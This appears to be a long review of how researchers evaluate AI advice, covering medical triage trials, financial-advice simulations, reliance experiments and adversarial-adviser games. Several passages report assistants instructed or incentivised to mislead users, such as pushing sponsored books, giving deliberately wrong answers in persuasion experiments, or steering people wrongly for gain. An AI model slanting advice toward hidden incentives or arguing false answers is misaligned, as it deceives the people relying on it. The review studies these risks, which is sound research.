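In the bluffing game Coup, players hold hidden role cards and can claim any role, truthfully or not. Any other player can challenge a claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) built an assistant that estimates the chance that a claim is true and recommends a challenge if it is too low.

In 500 simulated games, the assistant's recommendation was the better choice 57% of the time. Never challenging would have been the better choice 82% of the time, because most claims in the simulation were true. The assistant gave most weight to counting cards. At the start of a game, this method gives a 37% chance that a player with two cards holds a particular role, but it ignores that the player chose to claim that role.

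Without the comparison to the simple rule, a reader might take 57% for a modest success. The result also depends on how often the simulated opponents bluff. No person used the advice.

### Advisers who may want the player to lose

A weak chess player can see the whole board but can't always tell good advice from bad. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game built around this problem. A player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with the help of three human advisers. One was honest, and the other two tried to make the player lose. Someone else had assigned these roles at random and told only the advisers.

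The player is like a person who depends on experts, or on AI systems, that know much more than she does and may not be on her side. Any adviser can give a plausible reason for a move, and a player who could reliably check those reasons wouldn't need the advice. Researchers can use a strong chess program to calculate how much each suggested move would have weakened her position.

During a full game, the player can see which adviser's earlier suggestions worked out badly. People rarely have such feedback when they make a single large decision, such as buying a house. A test could remove this feedback by asking for only one move in a difficult position, which would also take less time.

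In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) studied rival advisers in experiments. Their theory predicts that giving misleading advice benefits an adviser whom people are ignoring. An adviser who used this strategy gained more influence over participants than an honest one. Pairs of participants who could talk to each other also followed the strategic adviser.

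### From games to real advice

The Crawford–Sobel game assumes that the user knows the assistant's bias. If she knows it is 0.12, she can subtract it. If she knows only that it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12, the best she can do with an exact number is subtract 0.06, which leaves her 0.06 off either way. Many real users don't suspect a bias at all, such as the readers who didn't notice that an assistant was pushing sponsored books.

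The instructions in these games also tell the model what it would gain from misleading the user. An assistant in ordinary use may have no such instructions. Any bias may come from its training, and its developers may not know how large it is. A model that discloses everything when a prompt mentions a bias of 0.12 could still slant its advice elsewhere, and one that sends an explorer the wrong way for money may never mislead a traveller who asks for directions.

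Small stakes make it hard to interpret what people prefer. In the chip game, access to the delegate raised an individual player's score by an estimated 0.028, from a baseline of 0.179. With an average bonus of $4.50, that comes to roughly 70 cents a game. Players who gave up that money to stay in control may have chosen sensibly, especially since the instructions didn't tell them that the AI bargained better than most people. With thousands of dollars at stake, they might delegate more readily or insist even more firmly on deciding for themselves.

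People can keep following advice that does them no good, and this seems to be the finding most likely to hold outside the experiments. The drivers made real choices for real money, and their mistake didn't depend on knowing the rules of a theoretical game. But they had only 25 rounds, and the chip game took less than an hour. Azaria and colleagues argue that a program expecting a longer relationship would have to treat its users better to keep them listening. That would be true only if users noticed when the advice was poor. The drivers learned how long their chosen route took, but not how long the other three would have taken, and a commuter who uses the same navigation app for years usually doesn't find that out either.

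## How can advice on health, money and personal life be checked?

Someone who asks an assistant whether to pay off a loan or put the money into a pension will wait decades for the result, which will also depend on share prices, her health and her employer. Researchers can't observe how she would have fared without the assistant. Advice about a sudden headache has quicker results, but it would be unethical to let a sick person follow bad advice as a test.

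Researchers have four ways to check such advice, and each treats something different as the truth.

| Method | What counts as the truth |
|---|---|
| Scripted cases | The answers experts agreed on |
| Projection | A model of markets, jobs or investors |
| Follow-up | What people report some weeks later |
| Business or service records | Sales, profits or treatment results after real use |

### Ten scripted illnesses

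*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on ten invented patients. In one case, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors revised the cases until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. An answer that named any condition on their combined list counted as correct.

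The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK, and most of them played the patient in two cases. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The study therefore compares chatbots with ordinary web search rather than with no help.

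| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | under half | about the same as with a model |

People who used the models chose care no better than the control group did, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

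The 60-point gap in the first column probably exaggerates how much of the models' knowledge was wasted. The scoring didn't penalize wrong conditions, which favors longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care has a single right answer and matters more to a patient. On that measure, the models alone scored about 12 points higher than the people using them.

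It is also unclear whether 100% was achievable. The four outside doctors listed conditions but did not choose a level of care, so the study doesn't show how often a doctor who had not helped write the cases would have matched the answer key.

### Where the conversations failed

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. So roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost because no relevant condition came up, and about 34 because participants left out one that had.

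Participants often left out facts that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

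Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

People with real symptoms might try harder than the participants, who did not have the symptoms themselves. Participants also received a flat £2.25 whether or not they answered correctly.

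Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, slightly more often than the models did alone, so an evaluator who had tested only with them would have concluded that conversation does not harm the choice of care. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well below the 94.9% for the models alone but far above the rate for real participants.

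The simulated patients were also poor at showing which cases people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Where they scored 10 points higher, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's. The simulation used one model with one short prompt, so it doesn't show how well simulated users work in general.

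### Do newer models do better?

All three chatbots date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October of that year, so their findings might not apply to newer models. In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance, one of the researchers responds to this objection by citing studies of newer models in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Those studies suggest that the same problems remain.

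Some newer work, however, leaves out the human user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which had no human participants, attributes part of the measured failure to how the test presents each case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after somebody has already turned a patient's complaint into a tidy case. It checks whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan, but these checks still measure the model's replies.

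The trial closest to a repeat of the experiment is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It assigned 6,360 people to DeepSeek or a search engine and gave each of them one of 48 cases. Participants first answered without the tool, which provides a baseline that Bean and colleagues lacked. The team also gave the cases to 33 experienced doctors, which should show how often doctors match the answer key. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

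Any new trial would also have a different baseline. AI summaries on search pages were still uncommon in 2024, but a control group told to use a search engine today would often get AI advice too.

Google researchers tested one possible remedy, having the assistant ask the questions. For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app to discuss their real symptoms with one of five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible causes. Two weeks later, they asked participants whether a health professional had given them a diagnosis.

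Among participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. An answer counted as accurate if the diagnosis was among the assistant's top five. A real clinician's diagnosis is in some ways a better standard than a script, but only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported one. The score also covers only the assistant's list and not what users did with it, which is where participants in the scripted cases lost the most.

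### A simulated lifetime of following advice

Financial advice can take 40 years to pay off, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated that period in *AI Financial Advice*. They first asked 1,000 adults in the United States to describe their finances to an AI model and ask it for advice on spending and investing. One participant asked only where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that.

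The team then built an economic model of working life with realistic pay, unemployment, taxes and investment returns. Each simulated person starts work at 22, retires at 65 and can live to 89. Every year of their life goes through the same steps:

1. The computer picks a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the financial details with the simulated person's own.
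2. GPT-5.2 answers the prompt.
3. A second query turns the written answer into amounts to spend, save and put into each of four kinds of investment.
4. The simulated person does exactly that, and the model works out their wealth and employment for the next year.

The standard of good advice is life-cycle theory, the branch of economics on how people should spread their spending and risk over a lifetime. By that standard, following the advice would improve on what most respondents do now. Nearly everyone over 30 would have substantial savings, and over 99% would own shares, mostly in diversified funds.

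GPT-5.2 did worse when circumstances changed. It told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings to draw on, and told retired people to spend too little. A detailed prompt written by the researchers made spending smoother, but the advice still let a portfolio drift with the market instead of restoring the intended mix of investments.

Small differences between prompts added up over a lifetime. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's summary of the study from MIT's business school, reports that prompts written by women led to about $50,000 (4%) less wealth at age 60 than prompts written by men. The gap between people with low and high financial literacy was about the same. Prompts from people who had never asked an AI for financial advice led to almost $100,000 (6%) less wealth than prompts from people who had.

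The gender gap arose because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less money into shares in response to women's prompts. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that didn't mention gender and added a random label, such as "I am a man". About a third of the difference in recommendations came from GPT-5.2 responding to the label, and the rest came from differences in what men and women had asked.

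A judge who compared two such answers might not notice any difference. Suppose one answer recommends putting four percentage points more into shares, and shares return five points a year more than bonds. The portfolio then earns an extra 0.2 points a year. If two people save the same amount every year from 22 to 60, and one earns 5.2% where the other earns 5%, the first ends up with almost 5% more. (These figures are invented, but the result is close to the gaps in the study.)

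More wealth is not necessarily a better payoff, though. Retired people who spend too little die richer, which is a mistake under the theory. Investing more in shares also carries more risk, and some of the women may have wanted less risk. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some differences in advice between men and women may be reasonable, because their life expectancy and income risks differ.

The simulation also assumes that everybody follows the advice completely, every year, for life. Choukhmane and colleagues treat how people respond as a separate question and study only the content of the advice. But this assumption favours the assistant in the comparison with current behaviour, because it compares perfectly obedient simulated people with real ones. Real people who kept to their own budgets for 40 years might also come closer to the theory.

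The simulated people also never follow up, and GPT-5.2 has no memory of what it recommended the year before. A real user could ask why this year's plan differs from last year's, or stop using the assistant because of the change.

### Investors who can lose trust

*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated user who always follows advice with a simulated investor who can ignore it. Four copies of a language model play the investor. One focuses on avoiding losses, one on finding gains and one on what other people are doing, while the fourth weighs their arguments and decides. The simulation also tracks the investor's mood, trust in the adviser and sense of market risk, and updates them after each conversation and each day's returns.

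The market uses historical data from about 2,000 Chinese investment funds, covering February 2021 to January 2026. Researchers can therefore run the same simulated investor through the same five years twice, once with the adviser and once without, which is impossible with a real investor. The benefit of the advice is the difference between the two runs.

The results include separate scores for how the investor fared and for the accuracy and personal relevance of the advice.

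| Adviser | Investor's outcome | Quality of the advice | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 60.99 | 15.37 | 53.96 |
| Fixed personalised rules | 64.85 | 56.28 | 61.09 |
| GPT-5 | 64.10 | 68.17 | 61.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.08 | 76.69 | 62.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.09 | 80.98 | 63.01 |
| Fin-R1 (specialised in finance) | 58.66 | 51.04 | 56.39 |

A simple program that applied fixed rules about suitability and risk left investors slightly better off than any language model tested, even though DeepSeek V4's advice scored almost 25 points higher for quality than the program's. Fin-R1, a model built for finance, left investors worse off than neutral information did.

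DeepSeek V4 still has the highest total because the total includes the quality of the advice. The published scores imply weights of 70% for the investor's outcome, 20% for value to the business and 10% for quality. Without the quality score, the fixed rules would come first. The first column compares how well off each adviser leaves investors, and the top four are less than one point apart.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (McCreadie, 2025) reports that, in a laboratory study with 64 real people, participants were more satisfied with an extroverted AI adviser even though it gave worse advice.

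Gong and colleagues adjusted their simulated investors to resemble 7,199 real users in how much risk they took and how they bought and sold when the market moved. The simulated investors matched users held back for testing well, scoring 0.88 out of 1 overall. But none of these measures covers how real investors respond to advice, which the benchmark needs to get right. If real investors lose trust faster than the simulated ones, or have little to begin with, the ranking could change. Gong and colleagues say that the benchmark isn't a substitute for testing with real investors.

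Replaying history may also favour newer models, because training data from after 2021 could show how the market moved. Backtests of forecasters can have the same problem.

### Asking people three weeks later

One way to check advice is to give it to real people and later ask whether they followed it and how things went. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a large trial of this kind, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

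By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The rate was 77.7% when GPT-4o had their personal details and 73.6% when it didn't. Among people who had described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, which GPT-4o gave without being instructed to. This high figure suggests that part of the 75.6% reflects how easily people follow, or say they followed, almost any friendly suggestion.

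The researchers measured the payoff as a single well-being score, calculated from ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and job satisfaction. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had talked about hobbies. At the follow-up, the groups did not differ, and both had roughly returned to their starting scores.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group and was, if anything, stronger there. Without this control group, the pattern might have looked like proof that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

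The trial found that personal advice did no more for well-being than the control conversation, a chat about hobbies. Every participant talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), has a similar limit. All its participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with the same underlying model, and only the instructions to the model differed. Its 14-day follow-up can therefore show whether the special instructions helped, but not whether patients gained from using an assistant.

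Self-reports are also weak evidence of what people did. Participants may have misremembered, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone who reports following the advice may have changed jobs, or may only have gone for one walk that they might have taken anyway.

The well-being score is a crude measure of whether the advice was good. Most career advice takes longer than three weeks to show results, and one 20-minute conversation is unlikely to change the average of ten questionnaires. The trial is good evidence against a large, general lift in mood, but its results would barely reflect the benefit to a participant who got excellent advice about a pay rise. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, so the finding of no lasting harm may not apply to a chatbot without such a filter.

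### Profits and patients

A shop's revenue can show whether advice worked, without anyone judging the advice itself. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an early trial of this kind, which ran in Kenya from May to November 2023. The researchers randomly gave half of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other half an online training guide. Four in five owners had never used generative AI.

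On average, the adviser made no significant difference to revenue and profit. Otis and colleagues then split the owners by how well their businesses had done before the trial. Those in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those in the top half may have done over 15% better. The researchers compared each half with similar owners who didn't have the adviser, so the result can't be explained by the fact that struggling businesses often recover and successful ones slip back, whatever advice they get.

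*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the stronger and weaker halves of the business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often took generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more, which raised their costs or reduced their margins. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

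A judge who read only the conversations would have missed this, since the advice was much the same for both halves. However, the trial did not assign owners to act on particular suggestions, so the explanation for the split is less certain than the split itself. The sales and profit figures may also depend on what owners told the researchers, since the study's appendix has a section on survey questions. The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

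A more recent Kenyan trial used patients' results to test AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health chain of clinics that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician is the user, but the patient receives the payoff. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All of those surveyed said it had improved their care.

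The later trial, whose results appeared in June 2026, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients. ReachMD, a medical news service, reports that their notes and treatment plans improved. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't, which is not a significant difference. According to Michigan Public (2026), the tool ran on GPT-4o.

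The tool may still have helped some patients. One clinician told Michigan Public that without it she would have sent a sick child home, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Treatment failure was so rare that even a useful tool could not have reduced it by much. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 73,000 patients per group. The real number would be higher, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Epocrates, a medical reference service, estimates that detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients, and says future trials may have to measure the quality of care instead.

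That would bring back the problem that records were supposed to solve, since somebody would again have to decide what good care looks like.

The payoff of advice may be easier to measure in farming, because almost every farmer has a harvest every season. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a planned trial of Farmer.Chat, an AI adviser for small farms, across 600 Kenyan villages. The researchers intend to measure what farmers know, which recommended practices they adopt, how much they harvest and what their households earn. If incomes don't rise, the researchers should be able to tell whether farmers ignored the advice or followed it without benefit.

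## Do people follow good advice and reject bad advice?

The Kenyan business owners all got much the same advice, but it seems to have helped some and hurt others, depending on which parts they acted on. A test that records only the payoff wouldn't show which parts those were. Its results also couldn't be used to predict what would happen if the assistant became more or less accurate, because that depends on how often people believe the assistant when it is right and how often they believe it when it is wrong.

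Take questions with two options, and look only at those where the user's first answer differs from the assistant's. Suppose the assistant is right in a share *a* of these disagreements. Users switch to its answer in a share *r* of the cases where it is right and a share *w* of the cases where it is wrong. Each good switch gains a correct answer and each bad switch loses one, so:

Benefit per disagreement = a × r − (1 − a) × w

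If users accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, an assistant that is right in 70% of disagreements gains them 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.38 correct answers per disagreement. If it is right in only 30%, they lose 0.18. This assumes users accept advice at the same rates in both cases. In practice they might become warier of the worse assistant, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

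### First answer, advice, final answer

Guo and colleagues' method for separating reliance losses starts with a participant who gives a first answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this sequence the *judge-advisor* design, with the participant as the judge.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

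Suppose a city manager expects 400 applications for a grant, an assistant says 500, and she settles on 440. She moved 40 of the 100 between her estimate and the assistant's, so her weight of advice is 0.4. If 480 people apply, the advice cuts her error from 80 to 40. If 380 apply, it raises her error from 20 to 60. The weight is 0.4 in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether she was right to move toward the advice.

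The example is modelled on the City Manager Game, an online experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026). It had 69 participants and ran as part of a university course. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert, but the researchers had written every recommendation in advance. Participants' first forecast, made before they saw the advice, counted for a quarter of their score, which gave them a reason to think it through.

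The weight of advice is unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the assistant had said 402 and the manager had moved from 400 to 410, her weight would be 5. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore left out rounds where the advice and the first answer differed by less than five, and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. They also fitted a single weight to all rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the difference is large.

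| Source of advice | Average of individual weights | Single fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The enterprise AI ranks last by one method and first by the other. Neither ranking means much, because the differences between the averages were not statistically significant and each source advised on different tasks. But anyone comparing weights from two studies needs to know how each study calculated them.

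With either method, participants kept a good part of their first forecast, much as players in the chip game watered down the AI's good proposals. In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers of differing quality and confidence, and they too used the advice less than they could have. People seem much easier to persuade when the adviser can argue its case.

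### Four experiments with unreliable assistants

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust in an assistant to its record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

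Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older model, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

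| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
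| 4, GPT-5 | Participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Participant confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the strongest evidence on feedback because it assigned feedback at random to 420 students. Students who got feedback followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the assistant with the good record. That difference was not significant, so there is no clear evidence that a bad record made the assistant more or less persuasive.

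The 67% is not a success rate, because in this experiment the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong and the students had been right, with an average confidence of 95%. Feedback had taught them which assistant to trust, and their trust made that assistant's first mistake more harmful.

Students without feedback had some ability to tell true answers from false ones. In the third experiment's first four questions, they switched to the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Yet those who had resisted false claims were just as ready to believe the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

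Some students saw a one-line hint stating an answer instead of talking with the chatbot. On the fifth question, hints changed 17% of answers and conversations changed 42%. A test that shows users only a recommendation may therefore greatly underestimate how much a chatbot can influence them.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five questions, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts. They had the same instructions to persuade, and in 48% of cases they had to argue against their own first answer.

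GPT-5 persuaded participants more often than human advisers did, but its advice appears to have helped them less. On the fifth question, advisers were right about half the time. Participants switched to GPT-5's answer in 78% of cases when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. By the formula above, GPT-5's advice gained participants 0.5 × 0.78 − 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.075 correct answers per disagreement, and human advice gained them 0.16. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-5 and human advisers did not differ significantly in how much more persuasive they were when right.

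An ordinary assistant isn't told to argue for false answers, and some of its real mistakes may be easier to spot. Even GPT-4.5 sometimes stopped defending a false answer it was told to argue for. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5. An evaluator who scripts bad advice should check that the user received it.

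### Questions chosen because the assistant gets them wrong

Another way to produce bad advice is to choose questions the assistant can't answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a model trained on such text would tend to make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

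In the first of five experiments, participants could ask the live model each question. In the other four, the AI's answer was one of three that the researchers had saved from the first experiment. Participants could always write "I don't know".

They did so for 36% of questions without the AI and 6% with it in the first experiment, and for 44% and 3% in a repeat. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. So the AI both filled gaps with bad guesses and replaced answers that people would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

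When a wrong answer carries no penalty, it is reasonable to guess instead of saying "I don't know", since even a poor guess might be right. In the last three experiments, some participants therefore earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

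One of these experiments reminded participants of the payment before every question. Among those with money at stake, the results were:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average payoff for six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | −3 cents |
| With AI | 16% | 8% | 76% | −36 cents |

I-don't-know answers throughout would have earned zero. The benefit of advice, calculated from these shares, was therefore −33 cents.

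Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the same experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on average for 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it wasn't. Payment raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, and their share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%. In the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Nobody could win more than 60 cents, so larger stakes might have a larger effect.

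These experiments don't show that access to AI makes people less accurate on average. The researchers picked the questions because the AI failed on them, and they state that they are not estimating how accurate assistants are. The AI lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on these questions, but the experiments didn't measure its effect on ordinary questions or how often users ask each kind. Suppose it raises accuracy by 30 points on ordinary questions. A user then gains 27.6 points overall if 5% of her questions are like the ones tested, and loses 3.6 if 70% are.

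Trap questions also go out of date. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Using saved answers keeps the advice wrong, but the experiment then tests how people respond to mistakes that newer assistants may no longer make.

### Letting people check the answer

Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants did. Outside an experiment, a user who doubts the advice can use a search engine. *Confirmation bias*, from July 2025, tested whether searching protects people from an AI that is right 75% of the time.

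In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, short of the 75% they would have got by copying its answers. Some participants also read the AI's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar topics. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI tools. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. On average they got 74% right, or 73% if they also had an AI-written list of points to check.

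Participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened with participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. *Confirmation bias* suggests that whenever people found support for one of the AI's claims, they took it as support for the whole answer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and got 73% right. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had the AI. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its result shows how much the measured benefit of advice can depend on the comparison. An evaluator who forbids searching might compare 71% with 55% and find a large benefit, while one who allows it might compare 74% with 73% and find almost none.

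People can also check one assistant against another. When the City Manager Game showed recommendations from both AI sources, final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to the participant's first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. With a first forecast of 400 and recommendations of 500 and 600, that comes to:

0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 500 + 0.28 × 600 = 493

An adviser who expects this can correct for it. Suppose the true number is 500 and the personal AI says 600. If the enterprise AI says 400, the two average 500. Liu and Sinchaisri tried this in some rounds, and the average error in the final forecasts was 24.9, compared with 30.3 with unadjusted advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. The errors didn't cancel completely because participants also gave weight to their own first forecast and didn't trust the two sources equally. An evaluator who scored the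 adjusted advice alone would rate it poorly, even if it led to better decisions.

### Different ways to offer help

People are less likely to see advice when it is harder to get. In ten rounds of the City Manager Game, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and ten seconds, but only 19.6% with a ten-character code and eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it. The codes got harder for everyone as the rounds went on, so fatigue may explain part of the decline.

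In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), an organisation that applies behavioural science to public policy, compared several forms of AI help in a study of 3,793 adults in the UK and the US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI. A second could click to chat with an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but its assistant encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

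Each scenario had two versions that differed in something that shouldn't affect the decision. In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel meeting room for their club, and then a library offered them a better room for free. Half had already paid a nonrefundable $300 fee, while the others had paid $30 and still owed $270. Either way, the library is the better choice. If more people keep the hotel room after paying $300, the difference measures the *sunk-cost* bias, the tendency to stick with something because of money already spent.

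| Bias | What differed between the versions | Gap without AI | Gap when people had to consult the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | $300 or $30 already paid | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | A taxi passenger caught or missed a flight | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | A random number, 100 or 50,000, shown before people estimated daily US births | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

In the taxi scenario, people had to choose between two routes for their next airport run. The one they had just used made drivers late less often, but many people switched to the worse route after a missed flight. The AI made this mistake much less common.

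The AI had the opposite effect in a fourth scenario, about magazine subscriptions. Some people could choose between a cheap online subscription and an expensive one that included print. Others also saw a *decoy*, a print-only subscription at the same high price, which can make the full package look like a bargain. The decoy had this effect on people who had to consult the AI, but not on people without AI. BIT's own trials of the assistant suggest why. The assistant warned that the expensive option was a pricing trick and recommended the cheap one when there was no decoy. When there was a decoy, it recognised the trick but still recommended the full package as the most logical choice.

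The evaluator can use this method without knowing which subscription each person prefers, but it measures only consistency, which is one part of a good decision. An assistant that told everyone to buy the expensive subscription would remove the bias completely, but some people would pay for a print edition they didn't want.

Drop-out also weakens the results. Among people who started, 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it and 65% of those given the reflective version. BIT found that people who left differed from those who stayed, so the AI groups may have been left with participants who were more patient or careful. The choices were also hypothetical. When BIT took the AI away and gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy scenarios, the groups did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that people had learned to avoid the biases themselves.

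### Setting the conditions of a test

A test should give people about as much feedback as they would get when making the same decision in real life. A programmer finds out within seconds that suggested code doesn't run, but somebody who buys a laptop may never learn that another would have suited her better. If an evaluator tells the laptop buyer the right answer after every purchase, she will look better at spotting a bad assistant than she would be in a real shop.

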